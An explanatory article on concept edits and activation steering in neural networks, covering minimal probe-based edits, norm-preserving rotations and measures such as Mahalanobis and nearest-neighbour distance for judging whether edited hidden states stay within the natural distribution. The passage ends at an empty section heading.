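# Keeping concept-edited hidden states within the distribution of natural activations

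## What is a concept edit to a hidden state, and why does its size matter?

A concept edit changes a neural network's hidden state, the numbers it computes while processing an input, so that the network responds as if some concept were present, absent, stronger or weaker. The network's weights stay the same. People make such edits to correct a network's mistakes one case at a time, to shift a language model's behaviour, or to find out what the internal numbers represent. The size of an edit matters because small edits often do nothing and large ones often ruin the output. A common explanation for the damage is that large edits create hidden states unlike any that occurred during training. Remedies based on this explanation include restoring the edited state's original length, clipping it to values that ordinary inputs produce, and moving it so that edited states as a group match the states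 of inputs that do have the concept.

### Hidden states, layers and probes

A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and computes a new list for the next layer. A hidden state is the list that one layer produces for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or a piece of a word). Many papers call it an activation vector. A hidden state z can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. The arrow's length, ‖z‖, is called the norm of z. Diagrams show this space in two dimensions, but in current language models it often has more than 1000, as Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

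Most language models are transformers. Each transformer layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward module, which works on one token at a time. Each module adds a vector to the hidden state instead of replacing it, and this running total is called the residual stream. A vector added by an edit therefore stays in the total through to the output, unless later modules cancel it.

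A normalisation layer rescales the hidden state to a standard size before each module uses it. RMSNorm, a common variant, divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries, while LayerNorm subtracts their mean before doing much the same. Both usually then multiply each entry by a learned constant. Doubling the length of a hidden state therefore barely changes the next module's input, but adding a long vector changes it a lot, because the rescaling shrinks the whole sum, including the original content. For example, if an edit of length 20 is added at right angles to a hidden state of length 10, the sum has length √500, or about 22.4. After rescaling, the original content has 45% of the weight it would have had without the edit.

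The natural distribution is the distribution of hidden states that the unedited network produces at one layer when run on ordinary inputs. A hidden state is off-distribution when it has very low probability under the natural distribution, by some stated measure.

To edit a concept, one first has to locate it, usually with a probe, which is a small model that researchers train separately on labeled examples to predict the concept from the hidden state. A linear probe computes the score w·z + b, where w is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of the hidden state z, and b is a constant. The dot product w·z multiplies matching entries and sums the results. The probe predicts that the concept is present if the score is positive and absent if it is negative, and the points with score zero form a flat boundary. A logistic probe also converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)),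 which is one half on the boundary. Probes this simple often do well. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, trained them on the layers of three language models from 2023 and 2024 and reached accuracies of roughly 90% for toxicity and 80% for sentiment.

### Correcting a classifier and steering a language model

Sometimes a person knows something that the network got wrong. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs et al., 2024) gives the example of a picture of a grizzly bear that a classifier labels as an otter. The user supplies corrected values for concepts such as "fierce" and "timid", a procedure changes the hidden state to agree with them, and the remaining layers compute a new class from the changed state. The motivating case is a doctor who finds a fracture or an oedema on a chest X-ray and wants the classifier's prediction to take the finding into account. Because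 the relation between findings and diagnosis may be nonlinear and unknown to the doctor, an edit lets the network work out how the finding changes the diagnosis, which the doctor would have to do alone when overruling the classifier.

In an early experiment of this kind, described in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) edited a small image classifier's third-layer hidden states to reflect whether the picture showed an animal or a vehicle. The edits modestly raised accuracy, from about 51% to 53%, without retraining the classifier. With a better-trained probe, accuracy reached 54%.

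In language models, this practice is called steering. The developer wants more of some quality, such as honesty or caution, in everything the model writes, rather than a correction to a particular fact. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes the usual method, using code safety as an example. The developer runs a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious ones through the model, averages each set's hidden states at one layer, and subtracts the malicious average from the safe one. Adding a multiple of this difference to the hidden states of a new prompt pushes the reply towards safe behaviour.

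### The smallest edit that satisfies a linear probe

Suppose a linear probe gives the hidden state z the score w·z + b, and the editor wants the score to be t. Which change δ achieves this with the least movement? The requirement is w·(z + δ) + b = t, or, rearranged, w·δ = t − w·z − b. Split δ into a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The part at right angles has a dot product of zero with w, so it adds length and leaves the score alone, and the shortest δ has none of it. What remains is a multiple of w. Since w·w = ‖w‖², the requirement fixes which multiple:

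δ = (t − w·z − b) w / ‖w‖²

The edit magnitude, the length of the change, is |t − w·z − b| / ‖w‖.

In a two-dimensional example, w = (3, 4), b = −5 and z = (0, 0), so the starting score is −5 and ‖w‖² is 25. The edit that reaches the boundary, where t = 0, is 5 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The edit that reaches a score of +5 is 10 × (3, 4)/25 = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. If the probe is logistic, the probability is 0.7% at the start, 50% on the boundary and 99.3% at a score of +5.

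Cheng and Amo Alonso prove the result for a range of allowed scores. A hidden state whose score is already in the range gets no edit, and any other state moves to the nearest point whose score is within it. With a logistic probe, the user can specify a probability p instead of a score by setting t = ln(p/(1 − p)). *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) uses essentially the same formula with a minimum score instead of a range, so the further a state's score is below the minimum, the larger the edit.

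### Fixed pushes and the probe-guided objective

Most steering is cruder than the minimal edit. It replaces z with z + αs, where the concept direction s is a unit vector and the strength α is the same for every hidden state. The minimal edit has the same form, but with s = w/‖w‖ and an α that depends on z. Many papers use a vector that does not have unit length, so α must be multiplied by that length to give the edit magnitude, and strengths printed in different papers can't be compared directly.

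A fixed α suits some hidden states and not others. In the example above, α = 2 moves the point (0, 0) to a score of +5, as intended, but moves the point (2, 1), which already scores +5, to +15. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, call the two resulting faults understeering and oversteering.

Laguna and colleagues needed something more general than the closed formula, because their probes can be nonlinear and can cover many concepts at once. They start from the same idea, the state z′ closest to z for which the probe q returns the desired concept values c′. Then they relax it into a trade-off:

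minimise over z′: λ L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired values, and d is the distance from the original state, Euclidean in the main experiments. The positive number λ sets how much L counts relative to d. Adam, a standard optimiser, searches for the best z′ in small steps.

This objective contains no target score, so λ determines how far past the boundary the state goes. With one concept, a linear logistic probe and the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability of the desired answer), the state moves along w until another small step would increase the distance term by as much as it reduces the loss term. This happens when the probability reaches 1 − 1/(λ‖w‖). In the running example, ‖w‖ is 5, so the edit stops at 80% when λ = 1 and at 99% when λ = 20. When λ is below about 0.2, the hidden state stays where it was because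 any movement would increase the distance term more than it reduces the loss term.

### Why practitioners push past the boundary

An edit of length 1 reaches the probe's boundary, but there are two reasons to make a longer one. On the boundary, the probe gives the concept a probability of one half, and inputs that clearly have the concept tend to score higher. The more important reason is that the later layers don't use the probe's boundary and weren't involved in training the probe, so any thresholds in their own computation may lie further out or in a different direction.

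Tucker and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier that encodes "animal or vehicle" identically in two neurons. A probe can reach perfect accuracy from the first neuron while the classifier's later layers depend on the second. Editing the hidden state until the probe's output changes then has no effect on the class the classifier predicts. Tucker and colleagues addressed this with dropout, which randomly blanks some of the probe's inputs during training, so that the probe has to use every copy of the information.

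Later work on language models measured the mismatch directly. In three models, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment with the best direction for changing it. The two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, with the better steering directions lying closer to the difference of class means. The size of the gap depends on the concept. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found an angle near 0° between the detecting and the controlling direction for output format (whether a model wraps its JSON in markdown), and about 83° for hallucination about entities that do not exist. At 83°, a step of length 1 along the detecting direction makes only 0.12 of progress along the controlling one. Someone who steers along the detecting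 direction would need a step about eight times as long for the same progress, nearly all of it sideways. (That is an illustrative calculation, and it assumes that only progress along the controlling direction counts.)

Even a direction that controls behaviour may need a large edit to have a clear effect. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied a feature of Gemma 2 2B-IT, a small model from 2024, that earlier research had linked to unfamiliar names. They set the feature to chosen values on 400 questions about entities the model did not know, and counted how often the model declined to answer. A value near the 95th percentile of what natural inputs produce raised that rate by 1.5 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. A value beyond anything in the unedited data raised it by 12 points. The published steering recipe for this feature adds a vector about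 twice as long as the hidden state itself, the same proportion as in the 45% calculation above. Some concepts need less. In the same study, moving hidden states along a refusal direction only as far as the average for refused prompts raised refusals by 29 points on 100 prompts.

### What failure looks like

In the mildest failure, the edit changes the probe's score but not the model's behaviour. Steering that works on average can also have no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual samples, according to evidence Braun reviews.

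A strong enough edit also damages abilities it was not meant to change. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the cross-entropy of steered models on a million tokens of ordinary web text. Cross-entropy is the average surprise at each next token, and its exponential is perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text. As the strength α moved away from zero in either direction, cross-entropy rose, at first with the square of α, and then levelled off because of normalisation. When α is very large, the added vector dominates the hidden state, rescaling removes the excess length, and the model produces the same next-token probabilities regardless of the prompt.

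Generated text degrades in recognisable ways under strong steering. When models were steered very strongly towards "joy", words like "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" were among the most likely next tokens regardless of context. At some layers and strengths, the most likely token was instead a hyphen or a full stop. Replies can also get longer. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method's replies grew from about 360 tokens to about 1000 under strong steering towards compassion, although two other methods showed no such growth. Ordinary benchmarks may miss the problem. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), falling scores for knowledge or fluency did not predict the collapse in coherence, which was earlier and steeper when the edit amplified a trait than when it suppressed one.

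### The off-distribution hypothesis

Pushing a hidden state a long way along a meaningful direction can produce nonsense. The off-distribution explanation is that the later layers were trained only on hidden states that actual inputs produced, so training did not constrain what they compute elsewhere in the space. A small edit leaves the hidden state among natural ones, where the later layers work as usual, but a large edit moves it into a region where their output is in effect arbitrary. Vogels and colleagues warn that interventions that are too strong may move hidden states outside the natural distribution of the target behaviour and so raise the risk of collapse.

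The hypothesis is that large edits move hidden states outside the natural distribution, and that this departure causes the failures. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, observe that researchers often assume edited states are realistic without testing this, even when they multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. They also distinguish departures that later layers are insensitive to from departures that trigger computations the network does not normally perform. If the hypothesis is right, an edit that changes the concept by the same amount but ends at a natural hidden state should do less damage. If the damage instead occurs because the direction is wrong or the edit erases other information, it should occur even when the edited state looks natural.

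## How can one tell that an edited state is off-distribution?

Testing the off-distribution hypothesis requires a measure of how unusual an edited state is. Any such measure needs a sample of natural states and a rule for scoring the edited state against them. Both choices affect the result, so an edited state can easily pass one test and fail another.

### Natural compared with what?

Suppose a language model is processing a negative restaurant review, and an edit is meant to make the sentiment positive. The edited state can be judged by three standards. It is natural for any input if it resembles the hidden states of some text, natural for the target concept if it resembles those of positive texts, and natural for this context if it resembles the state this same review would have produced with its sentiment reversed and the restaurant, dishes and style unchanged. Leaving the state unedited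 meets the first standard but not the second. Replacing it with a state from a glowing film review meets the first two but not the third, because the information about the restaurant is lost.

Stricter standards require reference samples that are harder to collect. Ordinary text is plentiful, but positive text must be labeled, and the context standard requires matched pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept.

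Papers often use "out-of-distribution" without saying which standard they mean. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to ordinary school maths questions because they are unlike the examples that defined its truthfulness edit. The hidden states of those questions are still natural for the model.

### Length and position along the concept direction

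The norm ratio is the length of the edited state divided by the length of the original, ‖z′‖/‖z‖. In the models Dalili and colleagues examined, last-token norms at a given layer typically vary by only a few per cent, so a large ratio is a clear sign that the edited state is off-distribution. In the earlier example, where the edit was twice as long as the state, the ratio is 2.2. A ratio near 1 is much weaker evidence that the edited state is on-distribution, since reversing the sign of every number in the original state gives a ratio of exactly 1.

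The position of a state z along the concept direction s is the dot product s·z, and its percentile is the share of natural states with a smaller value. Braun rescales this line so that the average state without the concept is at −1 and the average state with it is at +1. A mean shift adds 2 to every position, so it moves the average state without the concept from −1 to +1. An edit five times as long moves it to +9. If, for illustration, each class had a standard deviation of 0.5 on this scale, +9 would be 16 standard deviations beyond the average state with the concept. The percentile would be 100, the same as for a state just past the largest observed value, so it helps to report the distance in standard deviations too.

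Position along the line is also less informative for some concepts than for others. Braun found two tight, separate clusters for behaviours that are easy to steer, and overlapping clusters for behaviours that are hard to steer. Where the clusters overlap, a position of +1 is common among states without the concept.

A state's position along the concept direction and its angular concept score (the cosine of the angle between the state and that direction) don't measure how the state lies along the thousands of other directions. Dalili and colleagues point out that a prompt's hidden state can align strongly with the contrast between two sets of examples while having little in common with either set.

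### Ordinary coordinates in an unnatural combination

A two-dimensional example shows how much these simple checks can miss. Suppose each coordinate of the natural states has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, so natural states form a narrow band along the diagonal from lower left to upper right. An edit changes only the first coordinate, moving a state from (−1.5, −1.5) to (1.5, −1.5).

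The edit leaves the norm at 2.12. It moves the first coordinate from the 7th percentile of its natural values to the 93rd and leaves the second at the 7th, so both remain within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean. But this combination almost never occurs naturally. Among natural states whose first coordinate is 1.5, the second averages 1.35 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the edited value of −1.5 is 6.5 standard deviations below that average.

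Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the natural states and Σ is their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. The formula amounts to measuring the state's displacement, in standard deviations, along the directions in which the natural states spread most and least, then combining the results by Pythagoras' theorem. In the example, the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal and 0.1 across it, and both points are 2.12 from the mean. The starting point lies along the diagonal, so its Mahalanobis distance is 2.12/√1.9, or about 1.5, while the edited point lies across the diagonal, so its distance is 2.12/√0.1, or about 6.7. By this measure, about 31% of natural states are further from the mean than the starting point, and fewer than two in ten billion are further than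 the edited point.

Those percentages come from assuming that the natural distribution is Gaussian. Its density is then proportional to exp(−D²/2), so ranking states by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by improbability (*How is BERT surprised?*, 2021). That paper uses a Gaussian by default because, once the mean and covariance are fixed, this choice requires the fewest further assumptions, though it notes that hidden states don't always follow one. The assumption matters most when the natural states form separate clusters. If states with and without a concept are far apart, a state halfway between them may be in an empty region and still have a Mahalanobis distance of nearly zero.

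### Estimating the distance in thousands of dimensions

Researchers have to estimate the covariance matrix from samples, and they often have fewer samples than dimensions. A hidden state in the language model Llama 3 8B has 4096 numbers. With 400 samples, at least 3697 directions show no variance. The estimated matrix is then singular, so it has no inverse and D can't be computed. With slightly more samples than dimensions, the inverse exists, but the smallest variances are estimated as far too small, so new natural states look anomalous.

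The usual remedy is to simplify the matrix. Vogels and colleagues first reduce the states to their principal components, the directions of greatest variance. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, keep 200 components and add a term for the part of the state outside them, scaled by the smallest variance they kept. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) includes a version restricted to the top components and another, for a different description of the hidden state, that treats all features as independent. One can also add a small constant to every variance. Applied to the two-dimensional example, these simplifications give the following distances (an illustrative calculation):

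| Version of the distance | Starting state | Edited state |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 1.54 | 6.71 |
| Correlation ignored | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Widest direction only | 1.54 | 0 |
| Widest direction, plus a term for the rest | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 0.1 added to each variance | 1.50 | 4.74 |

The direction of greatest variance accounts for 95% of the total, but measuring distance along it alone makes the edited state look as ordinary as possible. This simplification discards the directions in which natural states vary least, where a small departure is most unusual.

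The right cutoff depends on the number of dimensions. A distance of 6.7 is extreme for two coordinates, but in a 200-dimensional Gaussian the typical distance is about 14. Vogels and colleagues therefore set the cutoff at the 95th percentile of natural distances, so 5% of natural states fail by construction. For a 200-dimensional Gaussian, for example, this cutoff is about 15.3, and a typical state could move almost 6 standard deviations along a single direction before crossing it. Measuring the position along the concept direction would reveal an overshoot in that direction much sooner.

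Many transformers have outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with values far larger than the rest. Suppose one coordinate is 200 and the other 4095 are each about 1 in size. Setting all 4095 to zero erases most of what distinguishes one input from another, but the old and new states still have a norm ratio and a cosine similarity of 0.95. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before comparing states reduces this problem.

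Token position can also make an unedited state look off-distribution, because the hidden states of answer tokens may be distributed differently from those of prompt tokens. Vogels and colleagues avoid mixing the two by taking every reference state from the last prompt token. They also separate prompts on which the model naturally shows the behaviour from prompts on which it does not. However, many methods then edit every token the model generates, and a reference built from prompt tokens may not apply to those tokens.

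### Nearest neighbours and local patches

Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the edited state to the closest state in a stored natural sample. It doesn't assume that the natural distribution has any overall shape, so it can detect when an edited state falls in an empty gap between clusters. The distance shrinks as the sample grows and is larger where natural states are sparse, so it needs to be compared with the same distance for natural states outside the sample. The local outlier factor, which *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* also uses, compares the density of samples around a state with the density around its neighbours.

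Nearest-neighbour distance is also a weaker test in high dimensions. If 4096 coordinates were independent with standard deviation 1, two natural states would typically be about 90.5 apart. Moving one of them by 10 standard deviations along a single direction would raise the distance to about 91.1, an increase of less than 1%.

Dalili and colleagues use many neighbours. They give each example a weight that falls with its distance from the state, sum the weights separately for examples of desired and undesired behaviour, and multiply the two sums. They then convert the product into a percentile against reference prompts. Their method uses this score to decide whether to steer a prompt at all, so the score measures how familiar the state is before the edit and doesn't check the edited state.

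Other measures fit a simple shape to each neighbourhood. Grant and colleagues fit a flat patch around each natural state, using enough directions to account for 95% of the local variance, and measure the distance from the edited state to the nearest patch. Since the patch extends indefinitely, a state can lie far from the data and still get a low score if it is close to the patch. Another of their measures reconstructs the edited state as a weighted combination of its neighbours. The weights must sum to 1 but may be negative, so states outside the region the neighbours occupy can also score low on this measure.

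### Comparing whole sets of states

Some departures from the natural distribution appear only when many edited states are considered together. For example, if an edit sent a thousand different inputs to the same natural state, every nearest-neighbour distance would be zero. Grant and colleagues therefore also compute a pairing distance, which matches each edited state with a different natural state.

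The most common check is a plot of the first two principal components, with natural and edited states in different colours. If the two groups are clearly separated in the plot, they are also separated in the full space. Overlap is weak evidence that the edited states are natural, because they may differ from natural states in the directions the plot leaves out. This happens in the two-dimensional example when only the widest direction is kept.

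One can also train a classifier to tell edited states from natural ones and test it on inputs it has not seen. Accuracy near 50% means that the classifier found no difference, but whether it finds one depends on what it can compute. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the edit that took (−1.5, −1.5) to (1.5, −1.5) reverses the sign of the first coordinate. Applying this edit to every state leaves the distribution of each coordinate unchanged, and a linear classifier does no better than chance. A classifier that uses the product of the two coordinates gets 86% right.

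High classifier accuracy can also be misleading. The classifier may be detecting a difference in topic or token position between the edited and natural sets, or a tiny constant offset that makes the sets easy to distinguish even though they are close together.

Earth mover's distance measures how far apart two sets of states are. If the states in one set are piles of earth and the states in the other are equally sized holes, it is the shortest average distance the earth can travel to fill every hole. The distance between the original and edited sets can't exceed the average edit magnitude, because moving each state to its own edited version is one way to fill the holes. The measure ignores which input each state came from, so shuffling the edited states among their prompts would ruin the edits but leave the distance unchanged. It can therefore test whether a set is natural for the target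 concept, but not whether each state is natural for its context.

### What Grant and colleagues measured

Grant and colleagues call an edited state divergent if it is outside the support of the natural distribution, the set of states that natural inputs can produce. They also call it divergent if it switches a later unit on or off in a way that never happens for natural inputs of the intended class. With real models they had only samples from the support, so they compared samples of edited states with samples of natural ones.

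They did this for three kinds of edit in language models from 2023 and 2024:

- For mean-difference edits, the usual kind in steering, Grant and colleagues replicated an experiment on how a model keeps track of which attribute belongs to which entity, using Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 100 contexts and four token positions at each layer.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list. The edit replaces the state with this reconstruction. They compared 2000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model with 2000 natural states.
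- Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the hidden space after which a few coordinates carry one variable, such as a yes-or-no condition in a task. The edit copies those coordinates from one input's state into another's. They compared 1000 edited states with 1000 natural ones in a Llama-based model.

The main measure was earth mover's distance, approximated with the Sinkhorn algorithm. Even two natural samples are some distance apart, so the baseline was the distance between a natural sample and the natural counterparts of the edited states. All three kinds of edit exceeded this baseline. The appendix adds seven other measures: nearest-neighbour and pairing distances, each in a straight-line and a cosine version, the distance from local patches, the reconstruction error, and an estimate of probability density.

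Grant and colleagues plot these results without giving numerical values for the three kinds of edit. They note that the earth mover's distance did not always match how far apart the states looked in a plot of principal components. For the mean-difference edit, they plotted layer 10 because it had the smallest excess over the baseline, and the separation was still visible.

In a small artificial task with ten classes, the hidden states had two meaningful coordinates and 16 of pure noise. When distributed alignment search was trained only to produce the right answers, the earth mover's distance between edited and natural states was 0.032 along the meaningful coordinates. Training it instead to bring edited states close to natural states with the same variable values reduced this distance to 0.007. The edits produced the intended answer 99.7% and 99.9% of the time, respectively, so accuracy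 barely reflected the more than fourfold difference in distance.

The distance predicted how accurate the learned rotation was on classes it had not been trained on. Across 30 training runs, it accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. But the runs used different training objectives, which could have affected distance and accuracy separately.

### Why swapping coordinates leaves a circular region

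Grant and colleagues also prove that copying coordinates between natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose that the states of one class fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r), both on the disc's edge, gives (r, r), which is √2 r from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge. This factor of √2 is the worst case for a disc or ball centred on the origin, because each of the two states contributes at most r² to the squared length of the result.

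They then show which convex regions (those without dents or holes) are safe from this. Suppose that swapping coordinate values between any two states in a region always gives another state in the region. For each coordinate, choose any value that occurs in the region. Starting from a state with the chosen first value, one can copy in the second from another state, then the third, until the state has all the chosen values. The region must therefore contain every combination of the values its coordinates take, and a convex region with this property is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In distributed alignment search, these are the axes of the learned rotation.

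Correlated coordinates do not fill such a box. Copying the first coordinate of (1.5, 1.5) into (−1.5, −1.5) produces the edited state (1.5, −1.5). The two original states each have a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.5, while the edited state's distance is more than four times as large.

### Distance and the mechanism behind an answer

Liu and Chen tested whether an edited state's distance from natural activations shows if the edit is harmless or triggers abnormal computations. They used four language models released between 2019 and 2024. To each model, they added computations that stayed inactive on every test prompt but that unnatural states could activate. They could then switch these computations off to identify edits that had produced the intended answer only by activating them.

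Liu and Chen then scored each distance by the probability that it is larger for an edit that succeeded by depending on the added computations than for one that succeeded without depending on them, where 0.5 is chance. On a task about gendered pronouns, nearest-neighbour distance and the distance from local patches scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the edits that depended on the added computations tended to be closer to natural states. On a task about verb agreement, neither scored above 0.62. Mahalanobis distance scored as low as 0.32 on one model and as high as 0.82 on another.

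Liu and Chen's test limits each later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer and measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored at least 0.82 when the added computations pushed individual neurons outside those ranges. Liu and Chen also built a version of the added computations that spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so that only the combination was unnatural. On the three larger models, the test's score for that version fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

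## Does preserving the norm keep an edit natural?

Preserving the norm only partly keeps an edit natural. Rescaling or rotating an edited state so that it keeps its original length removes the most obvious sign that it is unnatural, but the state can still point in a direction that natural inputs never produce. The method is popular because it takes little compute and because strong additive edits inflate the norm. However, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that strong edits could do more damage when they kept the norm fixed than when they turned the state by the same angle and let the norm grow.

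### Why length could matter

Normalisation removes a change of length from the next module's input, but not from the running total to which the module adds its output:

next state = z + module(normalise(z))

Suppose the state z has length 10 and the module adds a vector of length 2, which is 20% of the state's length. If an edit multiplies z by 1.5, the module still adds the same vector, but it is now only 13% of the state's length. A final rescaling before the output removes the overall length, so only these proportions affect the prediction. Multiplying a state by a factor β therefore has the same effect as dividing everything that later modules add to that token by β, which means later layers can change a longer state less.

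An ordinary additive edit thus turns the state towards the concept and, if it also lengthens the state, reduces the weight of everything computed afterwards.

### Formulas for controlling angle and length

To separate the two effects, write r for the norm of the state z and c for its angular concept score relative to the concept direction s. Let v be the unit vector along the part of z at right angles to s. Then

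z = r(c s + √(1 − c²) v)

The simplest way to preserve the norm is to add a multiple of the concept direction and then rescale:

z′ = r(z + αs)/‖z + αs‖

The final score depends on the length and angle of the original state, so the same α turns some tokens further than others. Rotation to a target score γ gives every token the same angle with the concept direction:

z′ = r(γ s + √(1 − γ²) v)

Multiplying the result by a norm factor β makes the length a separate choice:

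z′ = βr(γ s + √(1 − γ²) v)

When β = 1, this is strict rotation. An additive edit can also reach the score γ exactly, if α is different for each state:

α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

Aparin and Gaintseva's name for this is a matched edit, and it leaves the norm wherever the addition puts it. The table shows what happens to a state with norm 10 and score 0.1 when the target is 0.7 (an illustrative calculation):

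| Edit | Length along the concept direction | Length of everything else | Norm | Edit magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9.95 | 10 | 0 |
| Strict rotation | 7 | 7.14 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Rotation with β = 1.2 | 8.4 | 8.57 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Matched addition | 9.75 | 9.95 | 13.9 | 8.8 |

Strict rotation is the shortest edit, but it shrinks everything except the concept by 28%. Matched addition leaves the rest of the state unchanged but makes the whole state 39% longer. All three edited states point in the same direction, so the next module receives the same input from each. They differ only in how much weight later additions have relative to the existing content, which is greatest after strict rotation.

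### The right length in the wrong place

Suppose a hidden state has 4096 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its typical norm is 64. Its position along any direction fixed in advance also has standard deviation 1, so an angular concept score typically has a magnitude of about 1/64, or 0.016. Rotating the state to a score of 0.7 keeps the norm at 64 but moves its position along the concept direction to 0.7 × 64, about 45 standard deviations from the mean.

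The norm ratio is exactly 1, and Mahalanobis distance does not change either, because it equals the norm in this example. Rotating in covariance-weighted coordinates would keep Mahalanobis distance constant for other Gaussians too, but here it is the same as rotating in the original coordinates.

The figure of 45 shows how little can be learned from the norm about a single direction among thousands. It is not a prediction for any language model, because real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and their average may already have a sizeable component along the concept direction.

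### How constant are natural norms?

The case for preserving the norm rests partly on an observation by Pham and Nguyen (2024) in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*. They plotted hidden-state norms at each layer of three language models from 2023 and 2024 and found that, within a layer, the norms were roughly the same for desirable and undesirable answers. They called this magnitude consistency and argued that any editing method should maintain it.

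Later measurements show that this depends on the architecture and on which tokens one includes. Aparin and Gaintseva computed the norm's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean) for seven models released in 2024, using ten collections of text that included web pages, stories, scientific papers and code. Three-quarters of the way through the layers, the coefficient at the last prompt token was 6% to 9% in the six Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma-2-9B-it. Gemma's figure ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect the cause is Gemma's post-norm design, in which a normalisation layer also acts on each module's output.

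Pooling all prompt tokens raised the variation in norm to 100–479%, because norms depend strongly on position and the first token's norm in Llama and Qwen models can be far larger than the rest. Among generated tokens, the variation was 11–21% in the six instruction-tuned models and 90% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

The same change in length can therefore be unusual in one model and ordinary in another. The matched addition in the table lengthened the state by 39%. For a state of average length at the last prompt token, that would be about 5 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but less than 1 in Gemma-2-9B-it. Because lengths differ so much between positions, a norm-preserving edit has to restore each state's original length. Setting them all to a common length would itself create unnatural states.

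### From reflection to rotation

Pham and Nguyen built their method on the Householder reflection, a standard operation that mirrors a vector in a flat boundary. They train a linear probe with no constant term, so that its boundary w·z = 0 passes through the origin, and reflect a state z on the undesirable side to

ż = z − 2(w·z)w/‖w‖²

The reflection reverses the sign of the probe's score and preserves the norm. For example, with w = (3, 4), it maps (−2, 1), which has a score of −2, to (−1.52, 1.64), which has a score of +2. Both vectors have length √5.

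Next, a small neural network predicts how far the state should turn. If ψ is the angle between z and ż and φ is the predicted angle, the edited state is

z′ = (sin φ ż + sin(ψ − φ) z)/sin ψ

When φ = 0 the state does not change, and when φ = ψ it moves to the reflection. A larger φ moves it past the reflection in the same plane. The method edits the five layers whose probes are most accurate, and within those layers only the states that the probe classifies as undesirable.

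On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, Pham and Nguyen's method raised multiple-choice accuracy from 29.6% to 51.8% for Llama2-7B-Chat and from 36.4% to 52.3% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Mistral-7B-Instruct gained less than one point, well within the standard error. Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method that adds a fixed vector to the outputs of selected attention heads, reached 33.7% and 39.9% on the two Llama models. When Pham and Nguyen removed the angle predictor and used reflection alone, accuracy on the three models was 30.1%, 35.9% and 53.8%, about the same as with no edit. Reflection alone preserves the norm as exactly as the full method does, so the gain must come from where the learned rotation puts the state.

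The fluency results look more favourable to norm preservation. Perplexity on ordinary text was 13.7 for unedited Llama2 and 12.0 for unedited Llama3, and rotation left both essentially unchanged. Fixed addition at strength 50 raised them to 134 and 4303. At strength 200, it changed about a third of Llama2's multiple-choice answers, more often from right to wrong (20%) than from wrong to right (14%). But the two methods also edit different components in different directions. Rotation leaves any state the probe classifies as desirable unchanged and can turn the others by an angle near zero, while fixed addition shifts every token's state by the same amount. Perplexity may have stayed low partly because rotation changed the states for ordinary text very little.

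Vu and Nguyen's Angular Steering (2025) gives the user direct control of the angle. According to Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, it works in one fixed plane, spanned by the concept direction b₁ and a second unit vector b₂ that comes from comparing concept directions across layers. If p is the part of the state in that plane, the edit is

z′ = z − p + ‖p‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

The edit rotates p, the part of the hidden state inside the plane, to the angle θ and leaves the part outside the plane unchanged. Because p keeps its length, there is a limit to how strongly the state can express the concept. If ‖p‖ is 2 and the whole state has length 10, no choice of θ can raise the angular concept score above 0.2.

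Spherical Steering, which You, Deng and Chen introduced in 2026, doesn't have this limit. As Aparin and Gaintseva describe it, the method rotates each state along the shortest arc towards the concept direction until the state reaches the target score, as in the formula for strict rotation above. The plane of rotation contains the state, so it differs from token to token.

### Separating angle from length

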